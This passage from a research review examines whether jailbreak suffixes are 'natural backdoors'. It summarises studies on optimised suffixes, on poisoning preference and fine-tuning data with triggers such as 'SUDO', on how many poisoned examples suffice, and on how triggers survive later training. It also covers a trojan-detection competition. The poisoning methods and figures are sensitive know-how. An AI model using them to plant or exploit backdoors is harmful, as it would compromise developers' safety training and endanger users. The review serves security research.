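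Junking was also harder than an ordinary suffix attack. Rando and Vaiter cite earlier work in which a similar random search succeeded on every target with far fewer evaluations. That attack kept the harmful request, added a carefully written prompt template and typically used strings of about 20 tokens. In junking, strings of 100 tokens matched the target openings best among the five lengths tested, which ranged from 10 to 200. Rando and Vaiter conclude that meaningful text makes the search easier. This is plausible, but they compared their results with published figures instead of rerunning the suffix attack. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the request from that of the template.

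Finally, they measured the strings' perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. For a string of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{ppl}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

In all four models, the junk strings had far higher perplexity than text of similar length from 3,000 ordinary conversations. Rando and Vaiter infer that the models had rarely or never seen such strings in training. They take this as evidence that the weaknesses emerged during training without anyone planting them.

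The junk strings' improbability is only weak evidence that nobody planted them. The search draws tokens at random and does not reward fluency, so it would probably produce improbable text whatever the model had learned. Cherepanova and Zou's nonsense prompts had about the same log perplexity as random tokens (11.7 and 11.6), while natural prompts scored 4.1. Planted triggers can be improbable too, and one that Rando and colleagues planted was a jumble of digits and punctuation. A better reason to think that nobody planted the junk strings is that there is no sign anyone poisoned these four models.

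Junk strings also fit the definition of a backdoor poorly. A trigger changes an existing input, but a junk string is the whole input, so there is no request for the model to refuse and no original text for a person to compare it with. Rando and Vaiter acknowledge this difference and remark in passing that "natural backdoors are not backdoors". Ordinary suffixes are better evidence for the second premise, because they stop the model from refusing a request that is still in the input.

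### Whether a search could extract harmless text too

Rando and Vaiter used only harmful targets, so their results don't show whether the models are especially vulnerable to producing harmful text or whether the same search could extract harmless text, such as a cake recipe, just as easily. Their study builds on *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Stein and colleagues, 2024), which they credit with showing that GCG can force specific behaviours using meaningless inputs.

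Cherepanova and Zou included harmless text for comparison. They took 200 sentences or titles from each of four sources: Wikipedia, news sites, corporate emails and AdvBench's harmful strings. For each target, they used GCG to look for a 20-token nonsense prompt that would make the model produce exactly that text.

| Model | Wikipedia | News titles | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
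| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The harmful strings were the easiest targets in every model, but this may have little to do with harm. The harmful strings and Wikipedia sentences were also the most predictable texts, and models were generally easier to steer towards predictable text. Shorter targets were easier too: for targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 71% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, but for targets of more than 22 tokens, it succeeded less than 20% of the time with Vicuna and less than 10% with Llama. When the target was a random string of tokens, the success rate was below 3%. So the search can often steer these models to short, fluent sentences, but not to any arbitrary output.

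Cherepanova and Zou also compared their nonsense prompts with a plain instruction to repeat the target sentence. They measured how improbable Llama-2-7B-Chat found the target after each kind of prompt, using log perplexity:

| | Wikipedia | News titles | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a plain instruction | 1.9 | 1.92 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| After optimised nonsense | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.48 |

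The plain instruction was the least effective way to get harmful strings, as we would expect from a model trained to refuse, and the nonsense prompts were the most effective. This suggests that the model's training to refuse has little effect on inputs so unlike ordinary language, which is how Cherepanova and Zou interpret their results.

Other kinds of training can make a text harder to extract. Cherepanova and Zou tried to extract 60 sentences about Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B and from a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The success rate was 66% for the original model and 36% for the retrained one. No similar before-and-after comparison exists for safety training, so we can't conclude that it had no effect on the harmful strings.

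These results weaken the case for calling a junk string a backdoor just because a search can find it. By that standard, a model would also have a backdoor for every Wikipedia sentence that a search can extract from it. A more informative test would be to run Rando and Vaiter's search on harmless openings of the same length and predictability as the harmful ones. If it succeeded as often, success with junk strings would mainly show that the models are easy to steer and that safety training does not cover nonsense.

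To show that training created a particular trigger, researchers would need to connect the string to the training data. Cherepanova and Zou's results contain a hint of such a connection. Prompts that elicited Wikipedia sentences often included tokens such as "wiki", even though the target sentences never did, and some prompts that elicited news titles included "news" or "title". The models may have learned to associate these words with certain kinds of text. Researchers could check this by removing those tokens and measuring the effect, as Chen and colleagues did with "filename".

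### One string, many requests

Each junk string has only one target, so junking doesn't show whether one string can work across many requests. Meade, Patel and Reddy provide better evidence in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the 2025 journal version of their study of 13 open models. They tested whether a string works on new requests to the same model and, separately, whether it works on other models. Only the first test matters for the third premise.

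Meade and colleagues found that their strings transferred poorly to other models. They used GCG to fit 20-token strings to 25 harmful requests, usually for up to 24 hours per string, starting with the same groups of open models that Zou and colleagues had used for their most transferable strings. Some of the strings worked on other models, including Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. But the strings barely raised the average success rate on six models whose developers had trained them for safety on preferences between answers, using reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation. Strings from two other search methods, one of which produces readable text, also transferred inconsistently.

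Even when Meade and colleagues fitted three strings directly to both preference-trained Llama-2 chat models at once, two of the strings had no effect on either model. Many failures to transfer may therefore be failures to find a good string. Meade and colleagues note that transferable strings may exist even though GCG does not find them reliably.

Poor transfer does not count against the argument, since nobody expects a planted trigger to transfer either, but it may be evidence about where jailbreak strings come from. Tao and colleagues took transfer between image classifiers as evidence that natural triggers come mostly from the training data. If jailbreak strings also came mostly from shared data, we might expect them to transfer between two sizes of Llama-2. They did not transfer reliably, which suggests that they depend more on the details of each model.

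Strings did much better on new requests to the same model. Meade and colleagues tested them on 25 unseen AdvBench requests and four other sets of requests, including hate speech and controversial topics. They highlight four models that had learned to refuse by imitating sample answers, without preference training. Strings that worked on the original requests also worked on the new ones, and the success rate was higher on the unseen AdvBench requests than on the original 25. One set was noticeably harder, but the strings still had some effect on it. Most of the test requests were similar in length and style, so the strings might do worse on longer or more unusual ones.

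The third premise is therefore well supported for models that learned to refuse from examples. It is less well supported for preference-trained models, where the search often failed even on the requests it was optimising for. Zou and colleagues reported a high success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but their judge was more lenient than the trained classifier that Meade and colleagues used. Meade and colleagues note that most of their strings raised the success rate by about 50 percentage points or less, even on the model the strings were made for. Many of these strings work on many requests but still fail on a substantial share.

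### Safe without the string

Models that learned to refuse from examples also provide some of the best evidence for the fourth premise. Meade and colleagues trained one such model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of harmful requests, the trained model gave fewer harmful answers on average than Starling-7B-β, one of the preference-trained models. Yet within 100 steps, GCG found strings that raised the trained model's harmful-answer rate by at least 40 percentage points. After the same number of steps, the strings for Starling-7B-β and Llama-2-7B-Chat had no effect.

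Someone who tested only ordinary requests would have thought this model safe, which is how a model with a planted backdoor is supposed to look. Preference training isn't always enough to prevent the problem. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a small 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one with sample answers and the other with direct preference optimisation. Both were easy to jailbreak.

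Other models are not safe even without the string. Koala-7B, for example, often gives harmful answers with no added string. Even a model that refuses nearly every ordinary request may be unsafe in other ways. Peláez-González and colleagues describe attacks that change how the software samples the model's next token, or that write the beginning of the model's answer. A model can therefore be called safe without the string only for a particular set of requests under normal settings.

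### Hard cases

| Input | Works across requests? | Does a person read the request the same way? | Natural backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | Sometimes | Depends on what we ask the person | Disputed |
| Suffix fitted to one request | Usually only a few | Yes | Usually not |
| Universal suffix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Respond Spanish:" | Yes | No, it adds an instruction | No |
| Junk string | Does not apply | There is no request to compare | No |

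A universal suffix is the clearest case. The request is still readable with the suffix added, the same suffix works on most requests, and the model refuses them without it. If a backdoor's origin doesn't matter, we have little reason to deny that the suffix is a natural backdoor.

A suffix fitted to a single request is normally closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor, because it may do nothing for other requests. But some suffixes found this way work on many requests, as the strongest of Ben-Tov and colleagues' did. We therefore need to test a suffix on new requests before classifying it, and then decide how many successes are enough to call it a backdoor.

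Role-play prompts are harder to classify. Peláez-González and colleagues describe many of them as templates with a gap for the harmful request, so one template can be added unchanged to many requests. If the person judges what the text literally asks for, the story changes the request, so the prompt isn't a backdoor. If the person judges whether the model should refuse, their answer may stay the same with the story added, and an effective template would then count as a backdoor.

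The second question is closer to the original definition because the person answering it has to classify the request, and a harmful request inside a story may still belong to the class that the model should refuse. But on this reading, "natural backdoor" means little more than "reusable jailbreak". That makes the label less interesting, since people wanted it to identify something that a jailbreak shares with a planted trigger.

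In their blog post, Hughes and colleagues give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish when placed before any text. They say that this is, mechanically, a sort of backdoor, and that models have a near-infinite number of similar ones. They set it aside because it isn't malicious.

We can exclude "Respond Spanish:" from the definition without relying on malice. A person who saw it would also understand that the answer should be in Spanish, so the instruction changes how people read the input. If we ask only whether the model should refuse, the person's verdict stays the same, but the model has done nothing wrong by answering in Spanish.

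A planted trigger can produce exactly the same behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* describes models in which triggers planted during pre-training switch the output language. It finds that these triggers rely partly on the parts of the model that normally control language. If a person sees no instruction to change language in such a trigger, the switch is an error. The difference between this trigger and "Respond Spanish:" is therefore whether the input gives the model a legitimate reason to switch.

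### The rival explanation

An earlier paper, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), explains jailbreaks without mentioning backdoors. It proposes that safety training fails for two reasons. The first is competing objectives. Developers train models to be helpful as well as harmless, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pre-training, so a model may understand a request without recognising that it should refuse.

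Peláez-González and colleagues build their taxonomy on this account. Their competing-objectives group includes prompts that add a second goal to a harmful request, such as playing a character who ignores ethical rules. Other attacks in the group use persuasion or show the model examples of harmful answers to imitate. Combining several such goals makes success more likely, which makes sense if the prompt works by giving the model more reasons to comply.

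Jailbreaks that exploit mismatched generalisation include requests in simple ciphers or in languages that are rare in the training data, and harmful words drawn with text characters. The model learned enough in pre-training to understand these inputs, but its safety training may have included few examples like them. This group also includes attacks that write the first words of the model's answer, which exploit the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues measured.

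These explanations fit most human-readable jailbreaks better than the backdoor account does. A persuasive story works because of what it means, and a translated request works because the model understands the language. Calling either one a trigger leaves out the reason it works. We would also expect a persuasive prompt to keep working when reworded, whereas a trigger normally depends on a particular string or pattern.

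Optimised suffixes fit less easily, because they are usually nonsense to a human reader and it is hard to see how they could give the model a competing goal. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause for these attacks, lack of robustness. They suggest that training can teach a model very specific rules that fit noise or biases in its data, and that small changes to an input can then produce very different answers. This is close to what Tao and colleagues meant by a natural backdoor, and the backdoor account is most useful for explaining these attacks.

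Narrow safety training could still be part of the cause, since developers are unlikely to include much optimised nonsense in their safety data. *Between the Bars* reports that jailbreaks found with gradients are far from a model's usual inputs, even compared with prompts of very similar meaning. But it also finds that these jailbreaks change the model's internal state in a structured way, so the model isn't simply confused by strange text.

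The term "natural backdoor" describes what a string can do. Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are possible reasons why it can do it, so the two accounts are compatible. For example, a universal suffix could be a natural backdoor that exists because safety training was too narrow.

Further training could help test that explanation. Rando and Vaiter suggest including junk strings in safety training, and developers could do the same with universal suffixes. If the main problem is that models never learned to refuse requests that come with nonsense, training on a varied sample of suffixes should also protect against new ones. If each suffix exploits a separate learned association, training should help mostly against similar suffixes, as it did when Tao and colleagues retrained image classifiers on patches.

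## Planting a universal trigger through human feedback

Nobody knows exactly what in ordinary training makes a model respond to a universal suffix. When researchers plant a trigger themselves, they know both the string and the reason it works. Rando and Tramèr planted one by simulating a dishonest worker among the people who give a developer human feedback.

### The dishonest annotator

The attack assumes a training pipeline like one that Anthropic researchers described in 2022. In that pipeline, the same annotators write the prompts and compare the model's answers. The prompts are meant to draw harmful answers from a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse.

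The attacker works as an annotator, but ends their harmful prompts with a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Rando and Tramèr mostly used the word "SUDO", after the command that gives a user administrator rights on many computers. The attacker can't write the answers or edit the model's weights. Their prompts don't stand out, because every annotator on this task writes harmful prompts.

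The first target is the reward model. Let $t$ be the trigger, and let $x_{\text{chosen}}$ be the answer that an honest annotator would choose. The attacker wants the reward model to rank answers correctly without the trigger and the wrong way round with it:

$$r(p,\, x_{\text{chosen}}) > r(p,\, x_{\text{rejected}})$$

$$r(p + t,\, x_{\text{chosen}}) < r(p + t,\, x_{\text{rejected}})$$

The usual training method can produce this reversal without any changes. For each comparison, training lowers the loss

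$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(p, x_{\text{worse}}) - r(p, x_{\text{better}})\big)}$$

where "better" and "worse" are the annotator's labels. The loss is about 0.13 if the answer marked better scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The formula treats honest and dishonest labels alike. In the attacker's comparisons, the harmful answer has the "better" label, so to fit everyone's labels the reward model has to reverse its ranking when the trigger is present.

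Next, reinforcement learning has to pass this reversal on to the chat model. Leaving out a term that preserves the model's general abilities, this stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi(p)}\big[r(p, x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(p) \,\|\, \pi_0(p)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the chat model, $\pi_0$ is the version it started from, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from that version. The annotators wrote the prompts, some of which contain the trigger. A poisoned reward model gives high scores to harmful answers to prompts with the trigger. The attacker hopes that the chat model will learn to comply with any request that contains the trigger, including requests that were not in the training data.

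### Poisoning the reward model

Rando and Tramèr used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference data, about 42,500 comparisons, instead of hiring annotators. They picked some comparisons at random, added "SUDO" to the prompts and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested them on about 2,200 other comparisons. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the honest annotator's choice the higher score.

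| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

An accuracy of 73% is good for this dataset, because people often disagree about which answer is less harmful. If the trigger reversed every ranking, the 7B model's accuracy would fall from about 74% to about 26%, and at a 5% poisoning rate it falls nearly that far. At 0.5%, or 212 comparisons, the model with the trigger prefers the harmful answer more than half the time, but many rankings stay correct. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changes at any poisoning rate, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would not notice the poisoning.

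Higher poisoning rates also made the reward model more confident in its wrong rankings. Six other trigger strings worked about as well, including a single character and a row of question marks.

### Passing the trigger on to the chat model

To test the chat models, Rando and Tramèr collected answers to 224 prompts, both with and without the trigger. They then removed the trigger so that it could not affect the scores, and used an unpoisoned reward model to score the answers for harmlessness.

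The trigger began to work in both the 7B and the 13B chat model when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, and its effect was stronger at 10%. Adding "SUDO" had no effect on models trained on clean data, so the word was not already a jailbreak, and its effect came from the poisoned labels.

Poisoning the chat model took about ten times as much bad data as pushing the reward model's accuracy below half. One reason is that the attacker has little control over the chat model's training. They supplied some of the prompts, but the chat model writes the answers and the reward model scores them. The chat model has to produce a harmful answer before training can reinforce it, and a weakly poisoned reward model rewards such answers only slightly and unreliably. More poison strengthens that reward and also adds triggered prompts to the chat model's training. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that reinforcement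 learning from human feedback may tolerate bad labels because honest annotators already disagree so much.

A similar gap appears without a separate reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained by direct preference optimisation, with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned to make the models express negative views about AI whenever the topic came up. The models learned to prefer the poisoned answers, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote, possibly because the training rewards a model for rating one answer above another, which does not necessarily make the model likely to write the preferred answer.

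Rando and Tramèr report average harmlessness scores for the chat models rather than attack success rates, so we can't say what share of harmful requests the trigger got the models to answer. The scores also don't reflect a loss of usefulness. In the sample answers they print, models with 10% poisoning often reply with just an ellipsis when a harmful prompt lacks the trigger, which is harmless but isn't a proper refusal. The unpoisoned models often reply "Sorry, what?", so the problem seems to come from the training setup as a whole. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their models sometimes gave poor answers.

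They also doubt that a real attacker could corrupt 5% of the data, or about 2,100 comparisons. The attack relies on the developer using the same prompts in both stages and not checking the labels. A developer could make the attack harder by having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers.

### Why universality was difficult

Earlier attacks on language models had narrower goals, such as making a model speak negatively of a particular person or company. Rando and Tramèr cite one that needed only about 100 poisoned examples. A universal trigger has to work on requests and topics that never appeared with it in training, so memorising a set of answers isn't enough.

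Rando and Tramèr tested how much harder this made the attack by poisoning only conversations about murder. A 3% poisoning rate was then enough, but the trigger had little effect on other harmful topics. When the poison covered all topics, 3% was enough only if they ran the reinforcement learning stage twice over the data, and the trigger was still weaker than at 5%.

They then asked which part of training made the trigger universal. They trained 7B models on the same data, with 5% or 10% of it poisoned, but used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. This time the trigger did not carry over to unseen prompts and topics. They concluded that reinforcement learning caused the generalisation. In their summary of the study, they claim more generally that human-feedback training, unlike fine-tuning, can produce universal backdoors.

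### Fine-tuned triggers that did generalise

Later experiments contradict the general claim. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refused harmful requests. Their data included harmful questions with a trigger, paired with harmful answers, and the same number without the trigger, paired with refusals. It also included a larger set of harmless conversations. They tested the model on new questions, having removed any similar ones from the training data. One version, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them without it. The model behaved normally 93% of the time when the prompt contained a similar but incorrect trigger.

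Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found that the training data need not contain any harmful answers. Their poisoned examples paired harmful requests containing the trigger with the one-word reply "Sure". After training on more than about 50 such examples, small Llama models began nearly every triggered reply with "Sure" and went on to give a harmful answer 60 to 80% of the time. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful answers without the trigger stayed below 15%. This fits the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues measured, since the poisoned data supplied only the opening of an answer.

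In the same test, GPT-3.5 instead replied "Sure" and stopped. Souly and colleagues did plant a trigger in it by fine-tuning it on examples with full harmful answers, though GPT-3.5 needed more of these examples than Llama did.

| | Rando and Tramèr, fine-tuning only | Souly and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2 before alignment | Aligned chat models | Aligned chat models |
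| Answers in the poisoned examples | The more harmful of two existing answers | Answers that a grader had confirmed as harmful | "Sure" |
| Harmless answers to untriggered harmful prompts | Yes, most of the data | Yes, one per poisoned example | Yes, one per poisoned example |
| Did the trigger work on new requests? | No | Yes | Yes for Llama, in form only for GPT-3.5 |

The starting model is one likely reason for the different results. A trigger can only switch off refusal if the model reliably refuses without it. The later studies began with models that already did, whereas Rando and Tramèr's had to learn to refuse from the same data that taught the exception. Their fine-tuned models were also much less harmless than the ones trained with reinforcement learning, so the trigger had less refusal to remove.

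Another likely reason is that the poisoned examples were clearer in the later studies. Rando and Tramèr swapped labels at random, so in some pairs the more harmful answer may have been only slightly worse than the other, or not harmful at all. In the later studies, every poisoned example showed the model complying where it would normally refuse. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this consistency matters more than harmful content.

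All three datasets included harmful prompts without the trigger and harmless answers to them, so a lack of contrasting examples probably doesn't explain why fine-tuning failed. But no study has changed these factors one at a time. For now, the failure looks specific to one setup rather than a general limit of fine-tuning.

### Does the number or the share matter?

A poisoning rate of 5% is reassuring only if an attacker needs more bad data as datasets grow. A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, suggests otherwise. They trained 72 models and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When they trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, the strength of the trigger still depended mainly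 on how many poisoned documents a model had seen.

A trigger that switches off refusal is harder to study during pre-training than one that produces gibberish, because the model doesn't refuse anything yet. Souly and colleagues therefore used fine-tuning for their jailbreak trigger, and again found that the number mattered most. For Llama, they fitted the attack success rate with a formula in which $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the whole dataset:

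$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of about 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and about 76% in a dataset of 100,000. An attacker would need only three or four more examples to keep the success rate the same in the larger dataset. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the results equally well. The number of examples an attacker needs also depends on the training settings and rises when the model learns in smaller steps.

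Rando and Tramèr had reached the opposite view, that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. They based this on a run that went through the data twice at a 3% rate. It exposed the chat model to about 2,550 triggered prompts, counting repeats, but produced a weaker trigger than a single pass at 5%, which had about 2,130. However, the reward model was also less thoroughly poisoned at 3% than at 5%, which could explain the difference. They never changed the size of the dataset, so the number and the share always rose together.

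*PoisonBench* (2024) tested 21 models and found that the effect of poisoned preference data grows with the logarithm of the poisoning rate, and that larger models are not inherently safer. In a dataset of fixed size, the same relationship holds for the number of poisoned examples, so we still don't know whether an attacker on a much larger feedback project would need to poison 5% of the labels or about 2,100 of them.

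Clean data can make a trigger stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no other prompts.

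Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can't tell from the poisoned lists alone whether German goes with the task or the name, because the two always occur together. The clean lists have the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the only difference. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

Their experiments mostly used data that did not openly show the unwanted behaviour, unlike the poisoned examples in the jailbreak studies. Even so, they make it doubtful that either the number or the share of poisoned examples is enough to predict whether a trigger will take hold. The content of the clean data also matters, and a safety dataset full of refusals to untriggered requests may provide the contrast a model needs to learn the trigger.

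### Surviving later training

An attacker who poisons web pages also needs the trigger to survive everything the developer does after pre-training. Souly and colleagues found that keeping a trigger working can be much harder than planting it. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on 2,000 examples of answering German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the trigger almost stopped working. They also cite earlier work in which jailbreak triggers planted during pre-training mostly did not survive later training.

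Other planted behaviours can survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch as agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text so that a trigger would make the agent run an attacker's command, then used only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They counted an attack as successful if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts.

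When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, it worked 13.1% of the time in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. A rare string hidden in other text worked only 10.5% of the time in the largest model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, that rate fell to 1.4% in a single run. A small number of documents that is enough for one behaviour may therefore not be enough for another.

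These triggers may have lasted because nothing in the later training dealt with the planted command. Safety training, by contrast, gives a model many examples of refusing harmful requests, the behaviour a jailbreak trigger has to override. An attacker who wants to switch off refusal may therefore do better to interfere during or after safety training.

### Other ways to plant one

Several later studies plant a universal trigger through human feedback. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applies the same kind of attack to direct preference optimisation and three related methods, and questions how robust these methods are.

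Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, attacked a newer kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks whether the model has solved a problem, such as one in maths. This method has no human labels or reward model to corrupt, so they poisoned the training problems. About 200 poisoned problems, or 2% of the data, were enough. With the trigger, a version of Llama-3-8B trained on maths gave harmful answers 75.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% after clean training. But their trigger is a long set of rules and examples, so it resembles a role-play prompt more than a bare string like "SUDO".

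An attacker who has an aligned model's weights can plant a universal trigger without poisoned data. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025) describes a method that does this by editing the model directly. The method endangers people who download models from others, but it doesn't work on a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

### A planted trigger as a model of a jailbreak

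Planted triggers are useful for studying jailbreaks because researchers know the trigger in advance. Rando and colleagues used this knowledge to score a public competition in 2024, and Hughes and colleagues use it to test detection methods.

We also know that poisoned data caused the planted trigger. Rando and Tramèr trained two models that differed only in whether some of the data was poisoned, and "SUDO" worked in only the one trained on poisoned data. Nobody can do the same for a natural suffix, because we don't know which part of ordinary training to leave out. In the closest earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues removed single words from their triggers, which changed the input but not the training.

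But the planted model may have learned something different. On triggered prompts, its reward model scored harmful answers higher than harmless ones. Training therefore pushed the chat model towards harm, and some of its answers were more extreme than the request called for. A jailbreak only has to stop the model from refusing. Tan and colleagues' trigger is a better comparison here because, much like a GCG suffix, it produces an agreeable opening and the model generates the rest.

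A planted trigger also becomes effective through repetition. "SUDO" appeared in around 2,000 training prompts, while a string found by GCG has probably never appeared in any. A single planted word has little in common with jailbreaks that work in many wordings, but some planted triggers are less rigid. *GREAT* (2025) studies triggers that consist of a class of phrasings, and *PoisonBench* found that poisoning can extend to triggers that were not in the poisoned data.

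The biggest difference may be that an attacker who plants a trigger can choose almost any string, because training gives it its effect, whereas a search can only find strings that already work. Experiments with "SUDO" can show what a model does once a trigger has stopped it from refusing, but not why one nonsense suffix works on an untampered model and another doesn't.

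## What happened when people searched for planted triggers

Two public competitions have tested how well people can find planted triggers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, contestants were given the exact text that each trigger produced and had to find the trigger. In a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, contestants had to find a single string that switches off refusal in general, which is much closer to looking for a universal jailbreak.

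### A thousand triggers for a hundred outputs

NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes a track for detecting trojans, or planted backdoors, and a red-teaming track in which contestants tried to make a safety-trained model misbehave. For the detection track, the organisers fine-tuned two open models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model learned 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs.

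*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which a harmless-looking sentence about investing makes the model write a shell command that alters a system file. Each trigger was a complete prompt with one fixed output, so none was universal in the way that "SUDO" is.

Contestants received all 100 outputs, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the tampering. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 outputs. According to *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, a contestant's blog post, there were 26 entries for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one.

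The organisers scored trigger recovery separately from success in producing the outputs. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, define both scores. Let $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ be the intended triggers for one target output, meaning the ones the organisers used in planting, and let $P$ be a contestant's guesses for that output. The recall for the output is

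$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\; \max_{g \in P}\, \text{BLEU}(g, t_k)$$

BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each intended trigger, the formula takes the guess that resembles it most. A contestant's overall recall is the average over the target outputs. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), also uses BLEU. It measures how closely the text the model writes after each guess matches the target output, and averages the results over all guesses.

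The average of the two scores decided the ranking. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| UAT, an older gradient-based search | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA, a search made for auditing models | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, as adapted by the winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The leading teams got the model to produce nearly every target output. Straznickas and colleagues, who won on the smaller model, elicited all of them on their own computers, but a rounding problem lowered their official scores to 97% and 98%. But no team's recall of the planted triggers exceeded 17%, and random inputs score about 14 to 16% because short texts often share a few common words. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026), a later account by a contestant, reports that the best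 result was only 0.027 above random sentences.

Even that small lead may not come from recovering the triggers. One team started many of its searches from triggers the organisers had revealed, so its strings could have kept some phrasing typical of the intended triggers. The standard search methods did worse than random sentences, probably because optimised nonsense shares few phrases with ordinary text.

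Straznickas and colleagues improved on the public GCG code by changing the objective to concentrate on the least likely tokens of the target output, since one wrong token can change everything generated after it. They also tuned the settings, which cut the average search from 120 seconds to 17. Someone who had tried only the public code might have concluded that the outputs were hard to elicit, when the problem was a poor search.

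### Why the search misses the planted trigger

Contestants kept finding unintended triggers, strings that nobody had used in planting but that produced the same output. Straznickas and colleagues therefore tested whether the intended triggers stood out from the strings around them. They started GCG at an intended trigger $t$ for an output $s$ and checked whether it moved. If the trigger is a local optimum, no single-token change makes the output more likely:

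$$\log p(s \mid t) \;\ge\; \log p(s \mid t') \quad \text{for every } t' \text{ that differs from } t \text{ in one token}$$

In the final version of the smaller model, GCG started from the intended triggers and found no change that lowered the loss for about 33% of them. In an earlier version, which the organisers had released for practice, this share was only 5.5%. GCG tries only a sample of the possible changes, so the true shares of triggers that can't be improved may be lower. Fifty steps from the intended triggers reduced the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the earlier one.

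For about two thirds of the triggers, a search that started at the planted string would move to a more effective one. More computing time would not solve this problem, because the search optimizes for effectiveness and the planted string usually isn't the most effective. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, but none separated the planted triggers from other strings.

How well an intended trigger stands out depends partly on how the attacker plants it. The organisers trained the final model further to make standard searches fail, which probably explains why more of its triggers were local optima. Eliciting the outputs from a random starting point also became harder. A careful attacker could do the same, which might make the trigger easier to recognise but harder for a search to reach.

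Searches can find unintended triggers, so a defender who blocks every string found may leave the attacker's own string working. A string that produces a bad output also doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model, since Cherepanova and Zou could extract chosen sentences from models that nobody had poisoned.

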